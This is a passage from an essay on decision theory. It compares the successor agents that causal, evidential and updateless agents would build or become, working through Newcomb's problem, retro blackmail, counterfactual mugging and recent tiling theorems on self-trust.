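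*Parfit's Hitchhiker* gives the usual verdict that a CDT agent in this position dies in the desert. It can't escape by deciding to pay, because it can't sincerely decide to do something it knows it won't do once it is safe.

An EDT agent does no better. In town, it already knows that it is safe, so refusing to pay would be evidence that the driver had misjudged it, not that it was still in the desert. A TDT agent pays without having to change. It reasons that if its computation output "don't pay" in town, the driver would have left it in the desert.

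If a CDT agent in the desert could rewrite itself as an agent that pays, or hand its wallet to one, it would gain $999,000. The change would be worthwhile even if the driver weren't very good at judging who would pay. Suppose he rescues 60 per cent of those who would pay and 50 per cent of those who wouldn't. The expected gain is then 0.6 × $999,000 = $599,400 for an agent that would pay, compared with $500,000 for one that wouldn't. At these values, even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of rescue would justify the change.

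### Choosing a successor at 7 a.m.

Newcomb's problem shows more exactly what a CDT agent would build. Suppose that at 7 a.m. the agent can write a program that will play the game in its place at 9 a.m. The Predictor is reliable, but it could get its information at either of two times.

The predictor might scan the finished program at 8 a.m. and then fill the boxes. The program the agent writes then causes the scan's result, which causes the opaque box to be full or empty. A program that takes one box earns $1,000,000 and one that takes both earns $1,000, so the CDT agent writes a program that takes one box. A forum user who put a similar version to a few people who favour two-boxing reported that they would do the same.

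Alternatively, the Predictor might have scanned the builder at 6 a.m., worked out which program it would write, and filled the boxes then. Let p be the builder's estimate of the probability that the opaque box is full.

| Successor | Predictor scans the successor at 8 a.m. | Predictor scanned the builder at 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × p |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

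After a 6 a.m. scan, a two-boxer earns $1,000 more whatever p is, so the CDT agent writes a two-boxer. It does so even if it fully believes that the Predictor foresaw its choice, in which case it concludes that the box is almost certainly empty and that $1,000 is better than nothing. In both cases the Predictor correctly forecasts the program that will play at 9 a.m., and the only difference is whether writing the program causes the forecast.

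If the builder doesn't know when the scan happens, it can write a program that finds out, then takes one box after a late scan and both boxes after an early one. Suppose the two times are equally likely and the builder is sure that an early scan left the box empty. A program that always takes one box is worth $500,000 on average, one that always takes both is worth $1,000, and the one that checks is worth $500,500.

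The check therefore adds only $500, which matters if programs cost something to build. The builder could instead make a machine with one arm that can only pick up the opaque box. In this game, the machine earns what a TDT agent would earn. If it costs at least $500 less than the program that checks, the CDT agent has no reason to prefer the program. The machine would be a poor choice if the game might change, because it would pick up the opaque box even if the box held something dangerous. But it is far cruder than its builder and doesn't choose as a CDT agent would, so it is both a primitive approximation and a successor that follows a different theory, two groups that the original sorting kept separate.

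### Son-of-CDT

Son-of-CDT is the agent that a CDT agent would choose to build or become. Arbital describes a version built at 7 a.m. as using LDT about correlations formed after that time and CDT about correlations formed before. The builder can choose this design without knowing which problems its successor will face. If someone copies the successor at 8 a.m. and has the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma, the builder wants its successor to cooperate, because the successor's program determines what both players do. If someone copied the builder at 6 a.m. and that copy has since written its own successor, the builder wants its successor to defect against the copy's successor, because it believes it can't affect the other player's choice.

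*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a version of this dilemma in which the agent has two chances to change. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

1. The agent may modify itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may modify itself.
4. The copies play.

A CDT agent makes itself a cooperator at the first step, because it expects a payoff of 2 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. But if it misses that chance, it declines the same change at the third step, because by then it treats the other copy as a separate agent and would get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other copy did. Its preferences are the same at both steps, but it treats different facts as depending on its choice. Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" for the combination of an agent's preferences and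 its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's target drifts over time, and before the copying, the agent would like to prevent this. So it builds a successor that will always do what would have been best by the causal reasoning available when the successor was built.

The 7 a.m. boundary depends on what the builder can causally affect, not on the clock. Suppose someone copied the builder's code at 6 a.m. but didn't use it to make a forecast until 8 a.m. The forecast comes after the successor exists, but nothing the builder writes at 7 a.m. can alter it, so Son-of-CDT takes both boxes. It would also take both boxes if the forecast were made on a distant planet that no signal from the builder had reached. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor acts as if it controls things logically correlated with its actions only when they are causally downstream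 of its creation.

Later generations keep the original 7 a.m. boundary. Suppose Son-of-CDT builds another agent at noon, and the Predictor bases its forecast on a scan it made at 10 a.m. An ordinary CDT agent building a successor at noon would treat the scan as settled and write a two-boxer. Son-of-CDT writes a one-boxer, because the scan came after its own creation at 7 a.m. Its design therefore persists through further successors, including the arbitrary cutoff.

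### Would it build a full LDT agent?

One objector disputes this description by imagining a CDT agent that wants paperclips. The agent can keep control, hand it to Son-of-CDT, or hand it to an LDT agent that responds to correlations no matter when they began. The LDT agent would make more paperclips because it would do better in Newcomb-like problems whose correlations began before the handover. The CDT agent can cause this result only by building the LDT agent. Since it chooses the act that causes the most paperclips, the objector argues that it should build the LDT agent.

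The standard reply is that a CDT agent holds the earlier forecast fixed when it considers building an LDT agent. It therefore expects the LDT agent to find the same contents in the box as any other successor would, and to leave $1,000 behind.

In a later edit, the objector accepted that a CDT agent would never commit to acting like an LDT agent about existing correlations, but denied that this determines which successor it would create. The reply was that an agent that can freely modify itself is in effect choosing its successor at every moment. Neither CDT nor LDT gives special weight to actions inside the agent's own brain, so if a CDT agent wouldn't turn itself into an LDT agent, it wouldn't build one elsewhere either.

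The objector then identified the original argument's assumption that starting a successor would make the Predictor forecast again and put the million in the box. The argument works under that assumption, because the new forecast depends on which successor the agent builds. But then the correlation no longer predates the successor, and Son-of-CDT would also take one box. So the dispute depends on whether building the successor causes a new forecast, which is a fact about the problem and not about CDT.

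A second disagreement is over why a CDT agent would add an exception for early scans when it could simply adopt TDT. The answer depends on which programs it can choose. If it can write any program it likes, it adds the exception because it expects to get an extra $1,000 when the scan is early. But suppose it can only stay as it is or become a TDT agent, and it thinks the chance of a late scan is s. Becoming a TDT agent gains it $999,000 if the scan is late and loses it $1,000 if the scan is early. The change is worthwhile if 999,000s is greater than 1,000(1 − s), which is true whenever s is above 0.001. A CDT agent that couldn't easily include the exception would therefore adopt TDT in full given even a slight chance of a late scan.

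### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show that the boundary can be expensive. They start with a version that a CDT agent can handle if it prepares in time. A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market. An honest researcher can perfectly predict the system from its source code, and has written a virus that would cost the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. Once the researcher deploys the virus, the system has a day to stop it by paying $100 million. The researcher will deploy it only when confident that the system will pay.

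If a CDT agent finds that the researcher has deployed the virus, it pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, and so deploys the virus. But if the agent can modify itself before the researcher takes its code, it becomes an agent that would refuse to pay. The researcher then reads the new code and doesn't deploy the virus.

In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher works from an old copy.

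1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent knows this, and has a chance to modify itself so that it would refuse to pay.
3. The researcher uses the original code to predict whether the agent will make the change, and therefore whether it will pay.
4. The researcher deploys the virus only if confident of payment.
5. If the virus is running, the agent either pays or refuses.

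At step 2, let q be the agent's estimate of the probability that the researcher will deploy the virus. The researcher's prediction depends on what the original code does when the researcher examines it. A CDT agent has no causal influence over that, so it treats q as fixed. It expects to lose $150q million if it makes the change and $100q million if it doesn't, so it refuses, and would even pay up to $50q million to avoid the change. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent certain that its simulated copy will also refuse the change would pay $49 million to keep its weakness.

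The researcher predicts all this correctly, deploys the virus and collects $100 million. An agent that treated its own decision and the copy's as the same decision would see a choice between losing nothing and losing $100 million, and would make the change. Giving the CDT agent an earlier chance to make the change doesn't help, even if the researcher hasn't yet taken the original code, because the researcher will still look at the code as it was before the change. The agent therefore still thinks the change can't affect the prediction, and any successor it would choose to build has the same weakness.

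The researcher in this story is a perfect predictor, but blackmail could be profitable without perfect prediction. If refusal costs the researcher $150 million and payment brings in $100 million, a risk-neutral researcher would gain on average whenever the chance of payment was above 60 per cent. It is less clear how the researcher could predict the agent's decision from its original code. A learning agent may have had years of experience that the researcher knows nothing about, and the researcher would have to be confident that none of it would change the decision.

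A CDT agent would correct some faults in its decision theory, but it would resist correcting this one because, by its own reasoning, the correction makes things worse. Soares and Fallenstein use this case to answer the natural suggestion that programmers needn't solve decision theory because a capable AI system would notice and correct the faults in its own.

Bargaining may raise the same problem. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. According to Arbital, an LDT agent would get $9 from a CDT agent in either role if each knows the other's code. Some defenders of LDT think the CDT agent's successors would do just as badly. If the LDT agent has already worked out what the CDT agent's code leads to and settled on its demand, the CDT agent regards that demand as fixed. A successor that insisted on $5 would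 get nothing, so the CDT agent builds one that will accept $1.

But the LDT agent can exploit the successor only if it knows where the successor came from. A successor that could hide its origin, or pass as an agent that had always used LDT, might not be exploitable. It is also unclear which agents count as descendants of a CDT agent. If a single CDT ancestor is enough, the category might include an LDT agent whose human designer was taught by a causal decision theorist.

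Ignoring old correlations isn't always a disadvantage. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory (FDT), gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that doing so would make their life miserable. They have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they value existing even in misery. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable. Son-of-CDT, if its boundary falls after its father's decision, treats its own existence as settled, has no children, and lives a better life. Defenders of FDT can reply that such an agent is less likely to have been born in the first place. Whether the boundary is a fault therefore depends partly on whether we compare only agents that already face the problem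 or also include those that never exist to face it.

### What an evidential agent would build

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is similarly unstable, for similar reasons, but they don't describe its successor. We can partly work it out from another of their cases, evidential blackmail. An agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who again predicts perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message, which explains the whole procedure, if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent wouldn't.

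An EDT agent that receives the message pays because, given the message, paying proves that there is no scandal and refusing proves that there is one, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But paying only means that the message arrives when there is no scandal; it doesn't prevent scandals.

If the same EDT agent can build a successor before any message arrives, it will build one that refuses to pay. A successor that pays loses $100 million if there is no scandal and $150 million if there is, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A successor that refuses loses money only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Once the message has arrived, the agent will not build a successor that refuses, because doing so would be evidence of a scandal.

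Son-of-EDT, the agent that an EDT agent would build, also has a boundary at 7 a.m., when both builders in the table act. This boundary depends on what the builder has already learned, not on what the builder can still cause, because an EDT agent takes its choice of successor as evidence about anything it doesn't yet know.

| Situation | Son-of-CDT | Son-of-EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor scans the successor at 8 a.m. | One box | One box |
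| Predictor scanned the builder at 6 a.m.; builder hasn't seen inside the box | Both boxes | One box |
| Builder has already seen that the box is full | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Scandal message may arrive later | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay |
| Scandal message has already arrived | Refuses to pay | Pays |

For the same reason, an EDT agent would accept the change that a CDT agent refuses in retro blackmail. At step 2, the EDT agent doesn't yet know whether the researcher will deploy the virus, and making the change is strong evidence that the copy will make it too. So both theories can fail to recommend themselves and still lead to quite different successors. An agent that chose its policy without first accounting for what it had learned or when it was built might have neither boundary, which is part of the appeal of updateless theories.

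### Rational to build, irrational to be

Philosophers have long debated whether a person's act is rational if it results from a state that was rational to enter. A similar question arises about one-boxing if a CDT agent would build a one-boxer. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In his example, Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if he opens it, the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. The man rationally takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so the robber sees that threats are useless and has more reason to leave. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks that if the robber already knew how the drug worked, so that the burning did nothing to convince him, the burning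 would be plainly irrational even though taking the drug was rational.

David Gauthier disagreed. He argued that people do better by their own standards if they are what he called constrained maximisers, who keep mutually beneficial agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when they could gain by breaking them. In his view, if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. By that principle, the hitchhiker is rational to pay once he is safe, and a successor that a CDT agent had good reason to build would be rational to take one box.

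Parfit tests this principle with threats instead of promises. Two people are alone on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. The first keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the second, who sensibly responds by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a rationally acquired disposition, it is rational for the second person to refuse and die.

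Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made life go better. Parfit replied with a case in which the disposition had once saved the person's life, so it had done more good than harm even though it was now fatal. A third version of the principle would count only dispositions that are still beneficial when the person acts on them. That avoids the absurd death but no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps the hitchhiker while he is talking to the driver, but once he is home, if he could secretly keep the money, he would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to do so.

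Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to Gauthier's original argument. Gauthier started from the ordinary theory of self-interest and claimed that, by that theory's standards, we should believe his theory instead. Kagan's objection is that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict, and if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe by its standards. The same reasoning applies to successors. If CDT is correct, the one-boxer that a CDT agent builds acts irrationally at 9 a.m., and if CDT is incorrect, a CDT agent's choice to build a one-boxer is no evidence that one-boxing is right.

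The philosopher James Joyce, whom Arbital quotes, makes a related reply on behalf of CDT. Rachel takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while Irene takes one and gets a million. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were like Irene, because people like Irene find more money in front of them. In Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Unlike Rachel, a CDT agent at 7 a.m. can still give its successor those options, and it can do so without believing that leaving $1,000 behind at 9 a.m. is a good idea in itself.

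These replies show that an agent's actions aren't necessarily rational just because it was rational to build it. LDT's defenders have a separate objection, that a CDT agent works against itself. In Arbital's example, the agent pays $100 before the Predictor arrives to hire an assistant who will shoot it if it takes the clear box. If the agent later gets a surprise chance to send the assistant away for another $100, it accepts, because it can then take both boxes. If the Predictor foresaw this, the agent ends up with $800, less than if it had never hired anyone. Economists treat a similar predictable reversal, in which people pay to flip a switch and then pay again to flip it back, as a sign of irrationality.

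Schwarz answers this kind of complaint in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He argues that an agent controls only what it does now, so it should treat its future acts like another agent's. Two agents can each make the best choice available and still end up with a poor combined result, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same can happen to one agent at two times.

He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent first plays a small version of Newcomb's problem, in which the clear box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the Predictor forecast one-boxing. Before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins $25 if right and loses $75 if wrong, while betting that it was inaccurate wins $75 if right and loses $25 if wrong.

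| Plan | One-boxing forecast | Two-boxing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

The fourth plan is better than the first in both columns, and the second is better than the third, so a CDT agent that chose a whole plan at once would not bet that the forecast was accurate. But an agent that chooses one step at a time will make that bet when the time comes, because it trusts the Predictor. Knowing this in advance, it can take one box and expect $125, which is what it should do under Schwarz's preferred version of CDT. The better plan isn't available because the agent can't control both steps at once.

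A successor changes this, since its builder can fix both steps in its program. Suppose the builder writes the program after the Predictor has made its forecast, and the Predictor can't foresee which plan the builder will choose if the builder remains undecided. The builder must then choose a whole plan, and the only stable state Schwarz finds is perfect indecision between the second and fourth plans, which is worth $75. The builder would have expected $125 if it couldn't build anything. So if we accept his account, being able to choose a successor can leave a CDT agent worse off.

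Schwarz's argument gives causal theorists a consistent position, but they need one theory of what it is rational to do and another of what it is rational to build. Anyone designing an agent will want the second. Schwarz accepts that an engineer choosing a program for an agent's whole lifetime asks a different question from an agent already facing a blackmailer. He doubts that the engineer's answer would be FDT, because the best program depends on its environment, and somebody might reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about other people, changing its desires rather than its decision theory.

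### One act under two descriptions

The agent that writes a one-boxer at 7 a.m. expects the Predictor to scan the program at 8. It would get $1,000 by playing at 9 a.m. itself, but expects $1,000,000 if the one-boxer plays instead, so under the replacement test it self-modifies on the 9 a.m. problem. Choosing which program to write at 7 a.m. is also an ordinary decision of the kind CDT handles best, because the payoff depends only on which program the agent writes. This problem is action-determined, so the no-gain proof applies and the agent has no reason to let another agent do the writing. The two classifications are compatible because the first concerns who should choose the boxes and the second concerns which program to write.

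If the Predictor instead scanned the builder at 6 a.m., the 7 a.m. problem is no longer action-determined, because the Predictor has already responded to what the builder was going to write. A TDT agent in the builder's place would write a one-boxer, which would find the million. The CDT agent still wouldn't want a TDT agent to take its place, because it thinks the contents of the box are fixed and a one-boxer would waste $1,000. So this case doesn't count as self-modification under the test, although changing before the scan would have made the most difference.

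The test's result also doesn't depend on which decision theory a successor follows. After an 8 a.m. scan, the result is the same for a TDT agent, Son-of-CDT and the machine with one arm, because all three take only the opaque box. And if a TDT agent in China would handle every event as a CDT agent there would, at the same cost, a CDT builder has no reason to prefer either. Sending the TDT agent would then not count as self-modification under the test, even though its decision theory differs from the builder's. The machine has no decision theory, but sending it to play Newcomb's problem would count.

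## Does an updateless agent build itself?

CDT and EDT agents both have reason to build successors unlike themselves, because each wants its successor to do things that it wouldn't do itself when the time came. A UDT agent seems to have no such reason. It follows the policy that looks best given its beliefs before any observation. Building a successor also means choosing a policy, since the successor's program determines how it will respond to everything it might observe. If the agent makes both choices with the same beliefs and utility function, it should want a successor that does exactly what it would do itself.

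### The argument from policies

Let V(π) be the expected utility of following policy π, calculated from the agent's prior. The argument has four premises.

1. The agent follows the policy with the highest value, π*.
2. It judges successors by the same prior and the same utility function.
3. A successor affects the outcome only through the policy it follows, so a successor with policy π is worth V(π).
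4. The agent could itself have followed any policy that a successor could follow.

By the fourth premise, the successor's policy π was among those the agent chose from, so V(π) ≤ V(π*). No successor does better than the agent, and an exact copy does equally well.

This is the no-gain proof with whole policies in place of single options. The earlier proof required an action-determined problem, but this one also works when the payoff depends on what the agent would do in situations that never arise, because a policy covers those situations too.

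The fourth premise is false for the job in China, where the agent in America can't respond in time. A UDT agent would build a successor there for the same reason a CDT agent would. But it would want the successor to respond to each event according to the policy that is best under the UDT agent's prior, which an exact copy would do.

### Before and after the toss

Counterfactual mugging shows how the successor an updateless agent would build differs from the one an updating agent would build. A predictor flips a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. Nesov (2009) introduced the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* to ask whether giving up the $100 is an example of winning.

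Suppose an updating agent hears about the game before the toss and can send a successor to play. The predictor will base its prediction on that successor. A successor that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and one that refuses has an expected value of $0, so the agent sends one that pays. If the agent first hears about the game after the coin has landed heads, a successor that pays would lose $100 and gain nothing, so the agent sends one that refuses.

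| Agent and time of choice | Value of a payer | Value of a refuser | Successor it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating agent, before the toss | $4,950 | $0 | Payer |
| Updating agent, after heads | −$100 | $0 | Refuser |
| UDT agent, before the toss | $4,950 | $0 | Payer |
| UDT agent, after heads | $4,950 | $0 | Payer |

The updating agent doesn't have to build anything if it learns of the game before the toss. Nesov suggests a contract under which it would lose $1,000 if it refused to pay, making refusal more expensive than paying. He rules this out in his version by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss.

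An updating agent can also carry out its plans consistently. A comment under Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that a "sophisticated" chooser foresees that it will refuse to pay, so it never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. But before the toss it would still rather be an agent that pays. Its decision theory therefore seems not to be what the philosopher Richard Pettigrew calls self-recommending, which means counting itself among the permissible choices of decision theory. According to the argument from policies, UDT is self-recommending, which requires only that UDT rank itself at least tied for best.

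Paying after heads may still seem perverse. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a forum post, observes that the gain goes to a possible self that the deciding agent no longer believes in, so its size depends entirely on the prior. A symmetrical version of the game avoids this. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays nets $9,900 either way, while a CDT agent always refuses and gets nothing, so paying is the better policy for any prior. This is good evidence that an agent can lose by ignoring results it has ruled out, but it doesn't settle the original game, where an agent that refuses ends up $100 richer on heads.

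### Relying on the successor

If an updating agent would build something like a UDT agent anyway, perhaps nobody needs to work out UDT. One could run the updating agent, X, and let it produce its successor, Son-of-X. One critic finds this opaque, because predicting what will happen requires working out what X will turn into and then what that less familiar agent will do. The critic also finds it unmotivated, because anyone with a good reason to like the successor's design would give that design its own name instead of describing it as whatever X builds.

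The reply is that anyone who trusts X's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and anyone who doesn't trust them has a problem whether or not X builds a successor. The person who gave this reply agreed that Son-of-X is a poor thing to theorize about, but denied that this makes X a bad thing to build.

One can trust an agent's decisions on some matters and not others, but the reply treats trust as all or nothing. A CDT agent chooses a successor that does well with predictions made after the choice but poorly with those made before it. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) shows that this limitation carries over to counterfactual mugging. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent became updateless, Son-of-CDT refuses to pay, while Son-of-EDT may pay, just as the two differ in Newcomb's problem after an early scan. If X first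 hears of the game after the coin has landed heads, becoming Son-of-X gives it no reason to pay.

### What the tiling results prove

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, set out to prove what the argument from policies suggests. They divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another, relative to a set of possible modifications to it, if the first wouldn't prefer to make any of them given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments with those properties trust later ones, even when the available modifications could remove the properties. The definition of trust also applies to two separate agents, such as a person and an AI system. The agents in these results reason with probabilities instead of proofs, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

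In this model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to give particular responses to particular observations. Every such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that could alter its circuits with a soldering iron could instead pretend to. The effective policy is the original policy with each self-modifying action replaced by its counterpart and the forced responses written in directly. It produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

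UDT 1.0, Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, chooses each response separately, while UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. A UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter offers an agent a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and offers the buttons again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If a UDT 1.0 agent starts out 80 per cent sure that it presses red in the other round, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and presses green both times.

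For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues need only a fairness assumption, corresponding to the third premise above, that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This almost immediately implies that the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because that policy's effective policy is just as good. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because realistic agents do some of their thinking when they meet a situation, whereas UDT 1.1 settles every choice in advance with one calculation. No part of a UDT 1.1 agent therefore has to trust another part whose choices it can't predict.

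For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues add an assumption that excludes cases like the two buttons. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its responses also looks at least as good as the actual response when the agent considers that response alone. The agent's effective policy is exactly as good as its actual one, so at every observation its ordinary action is at least as good as any self-modifying action the agent might take. The proof is valid but depends almost entirely on the assumption, which Demski and colleagues call bold and unjustifiable because the agent trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good.

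The third theorem comes closer to describing an agent that reasons about its own later choices. Each self-modifying action can force only one later response and cannot force another self-modification. With these restrictions, the proof has five steps.

1. Forcing a later response is worth the same as taking the harmless twin when the agent was going to give that response anyway.
2. This can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and some response later.
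3. The agent expects to do at least that well if its later self aims for the best combination, even though it doesn't know which response that self will choose.
4. It is certain that the response belonging to the best combination is also the one that will look best by itself.
5. It is certain that its later self uses UDT 1.0 and will therefore choose the response that looks best by itself.

So the agent already expects its later self to act at least as well as a modification would force it to, and no self-modifying action is worth more than the best ordinary one.

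The weak point is step 3. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. The agent doesn't have to know its later choices, but it must either estimate their value as accurately as if it did or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues also doubt that a realistic theorem could remove every limit on self-modification. An agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience whether such changes are good.

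All three theorems show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. Like the no-gain proof, they allow it to do so when there is a tie.

Two later works loosen the assumptions. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its computation. The first paper had treated self-modifying actions as a separate class with known and certain effects. Dropping that class suits an embedded agent, because almost any action could turn out to modify the agent.

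*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed manuscript, addresses step 3. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε, and argues that a self-modifying action can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. It also argues that, for a suitable kind of learning agent, the average error shrinks to zero. If this is correct, it answers the chess objection in part, since the agent could learn how good its moves usually are. But the average error can shrink to zero even if the agent never stops making mistakes. An agent that made an error of 1 at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would have an average error of only 0.004 after 1,000 steps. The limit of one forced response per action, which is itself an assumption, keeps each mistake small.

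### When the timing of a choice matters

The fairness assumption excludes the possibility that an agent's decision today and its decision later have different connections to what other agents do. Suppose two similar builders will have to decide in ten years whether to send each other fuel. As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 2 if both send and 0 if both keep their fuel. Each builder is confident that the other's decision today would match its own, but in ten years they will be so different that their decisions will be unrelated.

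If one of them builds a successor today that is bound to send the fuel, it expects the other to do the same, so it expects 2. If it puts off the decision, its later self and the other agent's will both keep the fuel, so it expects 0. A builder that judges its options by these connections should therefore bind its successor, even if it is otherwise updateless. This breaks the third premise, because the same response in ten years is worth more if the agent settles it now.

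A similar difference could arise between people and the AI systems they build. A person's decision about what to program into a system may resemble other people's decisions, while the system's decision a thousand years later may resemble only those of other advanced systems.

Defenders of tiling reply that every such result needs assumptions, so it is more useful to ask when an agent tiles than whether it does. They regard the results as sanity checks that a theory behaves sensibly in easy cases. That is a fair description of the theorems, but in giving it they concede the point about hard cases. The assumption is safe if a predictor works out exactly which policy an agent follows, but much less safe if the agents merely resemble each other and the resemblance fades.

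### Which prior the agent keeps

The argument takes the prior as given, though a great deal depends on it. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. The agent has that figure only because it learned from the predictor that the coin was fair, so it can't decide what to do by ignoring everything it has learned. It has to start from a prior that includes the rules of the game but not the result of the toss.

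The agent's prior also has to assign probabilities to games that nobody is playing. A comment under Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, which gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused to pay the first. Let p be the prior probability that an agent will meet the second predictor, and 1 − p the probability that it will meet the first. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p, so a UDT agent pays only if p is below about 0.33. It uses this prior probability even after it has met the first predictor. Defenders answer that an agent has no more reason to expect the second predictor than a third that rewards paying. That seems right for most agents, but it is a claim about what their priors should contain, which UDT doesn't specify.

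*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* objects from the designer's position. It accepts that a capable agent would choose to stop updating for future decisions, but finds no strong reason for the agent to undo updates it has already made. If a designer who has seen the coin land heads builds a UDT agent whose prior gives heads and tails equal weight, the agent will hand over $100 for the sake of a world the designer knows isn't real. The designer can avoid this loss by giving the agent a prior that includes everything the designer knows.

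The post calls the opposite policy "premature tiling" and argues that agents should keep updating at least until they know more than their designers. It suggests either denying such an agent the means to modify itself, or designing it not to want to, perhaps by choosing its prior very carefully. This is a good objection to building a UDT agent with an ignorant prior, but it doesn't refute the argument from policies, whose conclusion is only that such an agent would build successors like itself.

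### Uncertainty about mathematics

The predictor could replace the coin with a mathematical question, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. An agent with enough computing power has no uncertainty about this, but a limited agent might reasonably treat it like a coin flip. UDT then needs a prior from before the agent worked out the answer, and there is no agreed way to decide how much mathematics that prior should contain. If it contains very little, the agent could end up paying a predictor who says "I would have rewarded you if the second prime number were 4".

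A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes a version in which agents search for proofs. The agent examines only short proofs, the predictor examines longer ones, and settling the mathematical question takes a still longer proof. The agent pays because it can prove that paying leads to −$100 on one answer and $10,000 on the other, and it can't find a better result for refusing. But it can't work out what refusing would have led to, because it doesn't know that the question is too hard for the predictor to settle. For all it can tell, the predictor may be able to prove the answer and would then reward everyone, including those who refuse.

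An agent that used probabilities could guess from experience that the question was hard. It could then think for a short, fixed time, choose the successor program with the highest expected utility, and run it. On this approach, being updateless about mathematics means being the successor of a more ignorant agent, so there is little distinction between UDT and Son-of-X.

But the agent can think for too little or too long before it chooses. If it stops too early, its beliefs about mathematics may be so poor that it picks a terrible program. If it goes on too long, it may work out the answer and refuse to pay, or work out what other agents have demanded and give in to them. Agents that bargain with each other might each try to commit first, and so think for less time than is sensible. Demski and colleagues acknowledge the danger of stopping too early, and call the prior of an agent with limited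 computing power "terrible". They would like such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that would benefit it, but don't yet know how to define an agent that does this.

A commenter on Soto's post proposes the simpler rule of updating on the results of computations but not on observations. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepts that it would lose money to predictors who ask about mathematics, but says it could guard against them by making another agent. That would help only if it made the other agent before it knew the answer. If it did, this version of UDT would also have a successor unlike itself.

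### Binding later choices to early beliefs

Soto raises a more general worry, which applies even without predictors or hard mathematics. An agent has to decide how much its later actions should depend on what it learns. More dependence lets it respond well to events but can also let others exploit it. No rule gives the right amount for every agent, so each must decide from its prior, before it knows which choice will help.

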